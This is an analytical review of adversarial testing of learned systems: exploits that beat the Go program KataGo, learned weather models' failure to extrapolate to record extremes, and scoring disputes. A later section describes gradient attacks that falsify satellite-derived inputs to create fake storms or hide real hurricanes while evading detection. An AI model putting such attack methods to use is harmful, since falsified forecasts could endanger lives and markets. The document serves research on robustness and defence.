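The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones over the rest, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, the adversary also passed, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

KataGo lost because the computer rules for these games give a player no points for an empty area that touches enemy stones, unless the player's own stones around it are already impossible to capture. KataGo could easily have captured the scattered stones but passed before doing so. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost in 247. Its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move in every game. Its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points one move before it lost by about 86.

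Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, so one could object that KataGo had really won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, and that they had switched off its optional features for human scoring. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that between a few per cent and 20% of its training games used such rules. The behaviour is therefore an error, but a fairly technical one that reveals little about KataGo's general ability at Go.

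An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game without search even to a program that made random legal moves, so random testing could expose this fault. A little search mostly fixed the problem. The trained adversary's win rate against the newer network fell to about 15% when KataGo had 8 visits per move, and the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

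Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can't affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But because it couldn't pass, the patched program sometimes had to move in a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

### The circular group

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a much more serious result. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, so the patch didn't cause the weakness. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, but an earlier version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched program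 at 4,096 visits.

The final position looks a bit like a target. There is a small clump of the adversary's stones in the middle, a closed ring of KataGo's stones around it, and more of the adversary's stones around the ring. If the adversary is White, the game goes roughly like this:

1. White places a small clump of stones that any good player would consider lost.
2. Black surrounds the clump, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
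3. White gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. White fills the ring's last liberties and captures it.

The ring is a single group, so Black loses all of it at once, along with a lead that had seemed decisive. Until late in the game Black can easily prevent this, for example by capturing the clump in the middle or connecting the ring to other black stones, but KataGo often plays elsewhere. Its value network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

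In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo's estimate was above 90% before move 10. The adversary began to build its clump at move 20, started to surround the ring at move 74, and closed the last way out at move 189. According to the expert, someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a move that saved the ring.

Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble evaluating groups that loop back on themselves, which are very rare in normal games. Researchers tested this with pairs of positions that differed only in the colour of one or two stones. The change opened the ring but did not affect the liberties, the best next move or the fate of any group. The two evaluations should therefore agree, so each pair tests a metamorphic relation. Many KataGo networks gave very different evaluations, which supports Wu's suggestion.

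A few signals in one of the network's later layers differed strongly between the closed and the broken ring. These signals also changed when KataGo later trained on circular positions. Wang and colleagues treat them as a starting point for finding the cause, which may lie in earlier layers.

### A circle of strength

Neither adversary is good at Go. One author, a novice, beat the circular adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary easily. A public version of the circular adversary played more than 2,300 games on KGS, an online Go server, and finished with a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice's level. These games may slightly understate its strength against people, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than a human's.

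The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human professional, and human novices can beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they give each player one number and predict results from the differences. Winning 97.3% of games implies a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues put KataGo at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, and the best human player at 3,845. The adversary's results against KataGo with 4,096 visits would thus imply a rating above 5,100, far beyond any human.

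Some weaker versions of KataGo were less vulnerable to the attack than the strongest one. As the circular adversary improved against the newest network, it won fewer games against a very early one. According to the expert, the early network, like many human beginners, plays a lot of unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happen to save the group. The stronger network has learned not to waste moves, so it depends more on judging correctly when a group is in danger.

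### Other programs and a human attacker

The circular adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that the researchers considered superhuman at the settings used. These rates are low, partly because the adversary's search was predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's, but they are still far higher than a player of its general strength should achieve.

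People did better. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run by someone else, the strongest one available on KGS at the time. He also won after giving the program nine free moves at the start, an advantage that would practically always let a human professional win. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the strategy successfully against several programs.

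An attacker may therefore not need access to the program's network. A person can also understand the circular attack and adapt it to an unfamiliar opponent, which is not true of the tiny changes that fool an image classifier.

### What more search can do

Feasible amounts of search reduce the fault but don't remove it. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits per move, and to 72% at ten million, in 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on powerful home computers. With unlimited search, KataGo would evaluate every position correctly, because it could follow every line to the end of the game.

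Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a second try at the last winnable position in each of ten games it had lost, to separate better judgement from other effects, such as a tendency to build fewer rings. It had chosen the wrong move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000.

However, those games came from an earlier adversary that had trained against less search. The final version's traps took more moves to play out. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

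### Training on known attacks

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against new adversaries trained by the same method. The table gives their main results, with some earlier ones for comparison. The compute column shows the adversary's total training compute as a percentage of the victim's. The figures for the undefended network are 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

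| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary | Compute | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original circular | 10% | 97% |
| Same | 10 million | Same | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, seeded positions | 4,096 | Retrained circular | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| Same | 4,096 | Retrained circular | 13% | 65% |
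| Same | 65,536 | Same | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, seeded positions | 4,096 | Larger circular | 9% | 75% |
| Same | 65,536 | Same | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | Adversary from round nine | 26% | 59% |
| Same | 65,536 | Same | 26% | 42% |
| Same | 512 | New circular | 5% | 81% |
| Same | 4,096 | Same | 5% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained circular | 467% | 78% |

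In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he had picked by hand from the adversary's games. He later increased the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This is a little like adversarial training for image classifiers, except that the difficult examples come from a fixed list instead of a new search at every step. The original adversary soon stopped beating networks trained this way, except when those networks used very little search.

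Further training of the adversary restored many of its wins. It still won by capturing rings, but it changed their position or the shape of the stones inside. These changes make little difference to a human player, who can defend against all of them by capturing the stones inside the ring. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a general rule for judging rings.

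The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo places two stones where the adversary can capture them, for no benefit. KataGo would then capture one stone in return, but that move would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary can use the captured space to save a group that was almost certain to be captured. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its inputs marks the forbidden moves. Unlike the circular attacks, this one becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more.

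The defence also made the network harder for humans to beat. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes Pelrine's games against the December 2023 network. With one circular variant, he needed more than twenty attempts to win at 512 visits. With the variant that uses a larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits after only two failures. His gift attack worked only at a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

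The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Later networks may be harder to beat after more training of this kind.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A fixed list of positions can only include attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to exhaust the possible attacks by training KataGo and the adversary in turn. In each round, KataGo first played 18% of its training games against the current adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained further against the improved KataGo.

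Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the adversary from the ninth round beat the final KataGo in more than half of their games at 4,096 visits. All nine adversaries used circular groups.

Some of the intermediate versions looked robust because the adversary in their round won few games. The ninth adversary later beat all of these versions, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training. As with attacks on image classifiers, a low success rate may only mean that the search was poor. Differences between rows in the table may likewise reflect the use of different adversaries. The May 2024 network lost more games than the December 2023 one at 65,536 visits, but this doesn't show that extra training made KataGo worse.

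The researchers also trained a new adversary from an early version of the original one, which had not yet learned to use circular groups. They gave it no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. These conditions are closer to those a real attacker would face. With only 5% of the victim's compute, the new adversary won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, it won 4% and stopped improving, whereas the original adversary had adapted to more search much more easily. The defence therefore worked against this attacker as long as KataGo had enough time to search.

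The defence also made KataGo clearly weaker in normal play. With 4,096 visits each, the defended program lost 66% of its games against the undefended network from which its training had started. Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict between strength and robustness in Go, and more training might remove the difference.

Their most encouraging finding is that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. Ways to generate varied attacks with less compute could therefore make this approach much more effective. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while someone attacks it, because a frozen program will repeat the same mistake game after game, which gives an attacker as many attempts as their resources allow.

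### What the vision transformer rules out

KataGo and most other strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine each point of the board with its near neighbours in each layer. Wu proposed that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group will survive, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond the Board* that a vision transformer might avoid this problem because it processes the whole board at once.

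The researchers trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. By their estimate, it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The compute figure in the table, 467%, is high because the transformer's training was short and the figure includes all the training of the original adversary. The extra training alone took less compute than the transformer's training.

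This experiment shows that convolution isn't necessary for the fault, because a program without convolution also has it. Convolution could still be a cause in the networks that use it, since convolutional networks and transformers could misjudge rings for different reasons. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer or some other design might not have the fault.

The researchers name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on groups that form rings. This fits the evidence, but the vulnerable programs also all use deep networks and tree search, and they all play Go. The fault survived the nine-round defence, which added games against a different opponent. However, that program started from a network trained by self-play, and the adversaries it played all used variations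 on one strategy.

A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical programs, one by self-play and one against a varied population of opponents, and then attack both with equal effort. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying population methods, but they didn't run this comparison.

### Evidence from other games

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Earlier researchers had trained adversaries against simulated robots that learned by self-play, but those robots performed below human level, so their weaknesses were less surprising. Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero, another program trained by self-play, and won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Their attack was also in Go, so it doesn't show whether the problem extends to other games.

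Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied attacks on self-play agents in several versions of poker and two small grid games. The attacker deletes some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses, whereas a Go adversary has to follow the rules. In the largest poker game, the victim lost an average of 0.09 chips per hand without an attack, 0.63 when the attacker deleted moves at random and 3.00 when a trained network chose the deletions. A trained attacker can thus do much more damage than random tests suggest, but any player would suffer from losing their best moves, however they had learned the game.

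One of Kujur's experiments bears more directly on self-play. In a tiny poker game, victims that continued in self-play under attack lost 0.975 ± 0.09 per hand, and victims that faced a frozen opponent lost 0.841 ± 0.36. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for Kujur's conclusion that self-play amplifies the attack. Both groups had also learned the game by self-play before the attack began, so the experiment compares ways of adapting to an attack and can't show whether self-play created a weakness.

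## Weather models and unprecedented extremes

Testers can check forecasts of ordinary weather within a few days. Forecasts matter most before storms and heatwaves stronger than any on record, but testers have few or no past cases of these to check a model against. Researchers disagree about whether learned weather models can forecast such events, and much of the disagreement is about how to score a forecast.

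### Stepping the atmosphere forward

A global forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, including temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at every point of a grid. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites rarely measure exactly at those points, so forecasting centres use data assimilation to estimate the values there. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes this as finding the state that best fits both the new measurements and a short forecast made from earlier measurements, allowing for the likely error in each.

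A physics-based model starts from this state and solves the equations governing the atmosphere one time step at a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind. Its most detailed single forecast is called HRES.

A learned model replaces the equations with a network fitted to past weather. FourCastNet, an early example, computes

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

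where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, M is the network and θ is its list of parameters. The state consists of 20 variables at each of about a million grid points. The training examples come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old measurements. Training adjusts θ until M turns each recorded state into something close to the state recorded six hours later. For a five-day forecast, the program applies M twenty times and feeds each output back in as the next input. Once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based ones.

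The equations of motion hold for a storm of any strength, but nothing similar constrains M on states unlike those in its training data.

### A delayed oracle

To check a new forecast, developers have to wait for the lead time to pass, which is the interval between making the forecast and the moment it predicts. They avoid this wait by testing models on past years that they left out of training, which gives them millions of correct answers for ordinary weather.

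The answers used to check weather models are still estimates. Researchers usually take them from either ERA5 or HRES-fc0, the states from which HRES started its forecasts. The two often disagree about extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted how often places on land broke their historical heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases and HRES-fc0 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

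Neither dataset shows how a storm stronger than any on record would develop, and such a storm might not occur for centuries. A tester can instead leave the strongest known storms out of the training data. Those storms are then stronger than any the model was trained on, and the tester can check its forecasts against how they actually developed.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

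Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but has never been observed. Meteorologists grade tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms generally have a lower pressure at the centre. The researchers prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

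| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All states with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only in the Western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |
| The same, but only in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

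The limit of 988 hPa roughly separates Categories 3 to 5 from weaker storms. It also removes a quarter of the data, so Sun and colleagues used the second training set to check whether having less data is enough to cause the failure. They trained five copies of the network on each set, with different random starting parameters. They tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which they treat as Category 5. For each storm, every copy made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting states.

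Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is a typical case. In almost all 255 forecasts from the networks trained on strong cyclones, the pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without them, the storm weakened at first and then slowly strengthened again, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on this second group would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen nothing in the output to indicate a problem.

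The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken, much as other networks' outputs tend towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Average scores did not reveal this. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong ones. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

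A range check on pressure would also have missed the problem. The reduced training set still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones are driven by the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The two kinds of storm have different wind patterns at the same pressure, so the network had been trained on such pressures but not in this combination with the other variables.

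Training on strong cyclones from one ocean helped the networks forecast them in another. The networks trained without strong storms in one basin still predicted that every tested storm there would intensify. The network trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the one trained on the full dataset on 3 of the 13 storms tested in that basin. This transfer is encouraging because the inputs indirectly reveal the location, so the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The Atlantic test was easier because most strong cyclones occur elsewhere and stayed in the training data.

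Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Around the centre of a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference approximately balances the effects of rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration of gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. A tester can check this without waiting for the outcome. However, within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke the rule whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. The check would have rejected the useful forecasts along with the bad ones, and a lack of physical consistency is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

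The experiment covers one model and one type of extreme. Sun and colleagues chose the model partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect the result to apply to other learned models that step forward in time in the same way, but they didn't test any.

### Records in heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested trained models on real record-breaking weather. For each grid point on land and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They collected all cases from 2020 that broke these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can account for many cases, because each grid point and time counts separately.

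The researchers compared HRES with five learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, an operational version of each, and FuXi. Across all 2020 weather, most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES. On the record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models usually underestimated temperatures during heat records and overestimated them during cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The models also predicted too few records and tended to make mistakes on the same events, so they are poor pseudo-oracles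 for one another.

### Why squared error predicts the mean

The replies to this study start from the fact that its learned models each give a single forecast. Suppose the record for some town is 40°C, and that the weather five days from now has an 80% chance of producing 36°C and a 20% chance of producing 42°C. The average squared error of a forecast x is

0.8(x − 36)² + 0.2(x − 42)²

which is smallest at x = 37.2, the mean of the two outcomes weighted by their chances. A model trained on squared error will therefore learn to predict 37.2°C. It never forecasts a record, though it has learned everything there is to know about the town's weather and a record falls one time in five.

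The table compares three forecasters over 100 such situations, with the errors in squared degrees:

| Forecast | Average squared error, all days | Average squared error, record days | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 37.2°C | 5.8 | 23.0 | 0 |
| Always 42°C | 28.8 | 0 | 80 |
| 36°C or 42°C at random, with the right chances | 11.5 | 28.8 | 16 |

A forecaster who always predicts 42°C gets a perfect score if only the 20 days on which a record fell are counted, despite 80 false alarms on the other days. Scoring forecasts this way rewards people for predicting disasters regardless of the evidence, a problem that Lerch and colleagues called the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

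Selecting days by their outcome also makes errors grow with the margin of the record. If the forecast is 37.2°C either way, the error is 4.8 degrees on a day of 42°C and 6.8 degrees on a day of 44°C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the mean underpredicts more as the selected outcomes become more extreme. If temperatures and forecast errors follow normal distributions, this underprediction grows linearly. A perfect mean forecast that explains 90% of the variation falls short on average by a tenth of the day's distance from the long-term mean, or 1 degree on a day 10 degrees warmer than usual. The straight lines that Zhang found therefore don't prove that there is a cap. But most of the variation in temperature is predictable two days ahead, so this effect alone should produce a fairly gentle slope.

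The last row of the table suggests that HRES's better performance on records isn't explained just by its being a single simulation of a possible future, which doesn't smooth extremes away. A random draw from the correct forecast distribution does worse than the distribution's mean on record days too, and this is true in general when both forecasts use the same information. HRES must have had more information about the records or predicted extremes too readily, or the learned models' forecasts must have been even more muted than a correct mean.

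Because of this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues ran two checks that are less affected by it. One counted false alarms as well as misses, and the other used only cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES performed better in both.

### Rankings that depend on the score

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, repeated the comparison for 2022 with several scores. Zhang, who led the study of records, is one of the authors. All the models in this comparison started from the same kind of data, and the researchers judged them against the same reference. The table gives results for HRES and two learned models, GraphCast and Aurora:

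| Record | Model | Records missed | Predicted records that didn't happen | Predictions per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
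| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES missed the fewest records of every type. For heat, this was partly because it predicted 50% more records than occurred. For cold and wind, it predicted about the right number, so overprediction doesn't explain its lower miss rates there.

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally came first, as in Zhang's study. But on a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer lead times. This score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres would probably prefer the opposite weighting.

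Another score measures how much information a forecast contains, regardless of whether its values are too high or too low. The researchers replace each forecast value with a probability distribution based on the weather that followed such forecasts. If a model predicts 39°C whenever 42°C is likely, this correction removes the shortfall. After the correction, HRES no longer had a consistent lead. An earlier paper by Biegert, Allen and colleagues, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), applied this method to forecasts for 2020 and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings.

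The correction relies on the same outcomes that are used to score it, so the score measures how well a forecaster could do with ideal adjustments to the model's output. Someone who acts on GraphCast's uncorrected output would still miss 70% of heat records. Zhang's warning is sound for that user, even if the output contains the information needed for a better forecast.

### Ensembles that give probabilities

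Forecasting centres deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each represent one possible future. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 20%. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, so evaluations don't have to compare a mean with a single simulation.

A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record is set and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In the example of the town, forecasting the true chance of 20% gives an average score of 0.16, while forecasting 0% gives 0.20 and forecasting 100% gives 0.80. Forecasting the true chance gives the best average score, so forecasters can't gain by overstating the chance of a record.

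Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, on heat records over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records that occurred were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. London's record temperature on 19 July 2022 was above every member of the physics-based ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

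An ensemble can reduce the share of records above every member by spreading too widely, and other scores that look only at records have the same weakness. Wessel and colleagues also tested a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, which is closer to what many weather services publish. It missed only 9–16% of records in this sense, as few as WeatherNext 2. But its probabilities implied about 1.4 records for each one that occurred, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's. The Brier scores are therefore better evidence of the learned models' advantage than the miss rates are, and the advantage is smaller by that measure.

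These results also depend on the reference data. They use HRES-fc0, on which both learned models were partly trained. Against ERA5, the learned models' advantage was inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble predicted records better at some lead times. The researchers therefore compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again did better, but by a smaller margin. 50–52% of record values at the stations exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

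Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one for the same year, and looked separately at records broken by larger margins. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles scored better on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage on heat grew with the margin, the opposite of what a cap on their forecasts would suggest. For wind, the advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

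Part of the growing lead on heat came from the physics-based ensemble predicting too many extreme records, but Wessel and colleagues had found that it predicted too few. The two studies used different reference data and grids, and their disagreement shows how uncertain the right answer is even after the event. Both cover only 2022, so a few large heatwaves may have influenced the results.

### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

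Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined 178 tropical cyclones, which are much rarer than local heat records. They scored each ensemble by the probability it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data, and GenCast did better for 78%. On storms from 2021 to 2023, an earlier version of GenCast did better in 68% of its comparisons.

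These scores include only ensemble members that contained the storm. But FGN predicted the 2025 storms in 79% of its members on average, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble, so its lead doesn't seem to come from leaving out difficult storms. The study looked only at real storms, so it doesn't measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms.

The learned models did less well on strength. Both FGN and GenCast usually underestimated the peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Part of the reason is probably that both models learned from ERA5, in which cyclone winds are too weak, before their final training on HRES-fc0. Their wind strengths remained close to ERA5's, although the final training should have moved them towards stronger winds.

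### Missing an extreme and failing to extrapolate

A learned model can underpredict an extreme even if its training data contains many similar ones. It may be predicting the mean of several possible outcomes, or it may have been trained on data in which extremes are too weak. Better training targets or better data could fix these problems. They differ from a failure to extrapolate, in which the model gets the event wrong because nothing like it was in the training data.

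Zhang's study can't separate these causes, since the learned models differed from HRES in all of these respects at once. But the networks in the removal experiment had the same design, training method and data source, and differed only in which storms they were trained on. Smoothing and weak winds in ERA5 affected all of these networks, so those flaws can't explain why only the networks trained without strong cyclones stopped near 980 hPa. This remains the clearest evidence that a learned weather model can fail to extrapolate.

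The good results on heat records don't contradict the removal experiment, because a local record is a milder test than a storm with no equal anywhere in the training data. A temperature that breaks London's July record is ordinary in southern Spain, and the ocean-basin experiment suggests that a network can use examples from one region in another. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble with unprecedented events because these models train on the same historical data. The results for 2022 are evidence against this for local heat records, but Wessel and colleagues say they haven't ruled out limits to extrapolation. Repeating the removal experiment with a model such as FGN would be a much more direct test.

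For now, there is a good case for Zhang's advice to keep running physics-based models alongside learned ones. Giving rare events more weight when training a model would help only with events that are in its data. Sun and colleagues suggest adding strong storms simulated by physics-based models, although it isn't clear how to fit an artificial storm into a realistic global atmosphere.

### Manipulated observations

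Forecasts also depend on measurements from many countries, and someone could falsify those measurements. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that forecasting centres assimilate, and nearly a hundred weather satellites are in use. Imgrund and colleagues consider attackers who break into a ground station or tamper with transmissions, as well as a government that alters its own satellites' data to harm another country. A false wind forecast could distort electricity markets, and people could die if falsified data hid a hurricane from forecasters.

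An attack on GenCast uses gradient search, like the attacks on image classifiers, to find small changes to the two most recent states of the atmosphere that push a later forecast towards a chosen target, such as strong winds over London. GenCast is harder to attack this way because it produces each step of a forecast by starting with random noise and gradually removing it in many stages, and following the gradient through all of them takes too much computation. The attack therefore approximates the process with fewer stages.

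The changes also had to average zero for each variable and stay within normal measurement uncertainty. Altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, a smaller share than a single polar-orbiting satellite contributes, was enough to create false heatwaves, storms and heavy rain in the forecast. The attack could also hide real events, and in one test it moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. A detector found fewer than 3.1% of the manipulations even under ideal conditions. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed another attack and also found that small, targeted changes to the starting state can greatly alter a forecast.

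Imgrund and colleagues conclude that forecasting centres should delay large-scale use of learned models unless they can fully trust their data. The attacker in their study knows all the model's parameters, which is realistic for published models, but also alters the assimilated state directly. A real attacker would have to falsify raw measurements and predict how data assimilation would combine them with all the other measurements.

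The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small difference today can grow into a different storm next week. A slight change in the input can therefore change the correct forecast, whereas it wouldn't change the correct label of a photograph. Some forecasts made from altered data may be correct for the altered starting state. A forecast that goes wrong because of falsified data is dangerous even if it is correct for that state, but the error alone doesn't prove that the learned model is less reliable than a physics-based one.

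Random errors do much less damage. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to the starting state for the 2018 hurricane and ran 30 forecasts at each noise level. The predicted path stayed accurate with noise of up to 10% of each variable's normal variation. At 50%, the predicted storm still moved in roughly the right direction. The model underestimated the storm's strength even with no noise, as it did at every other level, so the noise didn't cause that error.

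Noise that shifted all values in one direction made the forecasts meaningless within a few steps. The smallest such shift was 2% of a variable's average, or about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth for pressure, which an ordinary quality check would detect. When given completely random numbers in place of an atmosphere, the model produced smooth, coherent weather after a few steps, so a plausible-looking forecast is not evidence that the starting data made sense.

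### Storms built by gradient search

The same kind of search can help disaster planners. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used it to turn an ordinary hurricane into a possible but unobserved one. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in September 2022, and looked for a starting state that would instead lead to a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the east coast of the United States in 2012.

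They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the equations of motion for large-scale air flow and uses a network for the processes that its grid can't represent. The search repeated the following steps 1,000 times:

1. Run a two-day forecast from the current starting state.
2. Measure how far the forecast is from a very deep low at a chosen point near Sandy's landfall.
3. Add penalties for moving away from the real starting state and for sudden jumps in the first hour.
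4. Use the gradient of this total to adjust the starting state slightly.

The unaltered forecast had a low of 976 hPa near Nova Scotia. In the altered one, the storm turned west and reached 919 hPa off the east coast, more than 20 hPa deeper than Sandy. When the penalty for changing the starting state was five times as strong, the low was about as deep as Sandy's. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, which shifted a trough of cold air so that it merged with the storm. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of a similar average size, and none came close to this storm in position or strength, so an ensemble of ordinary size would almost certainly not include it.

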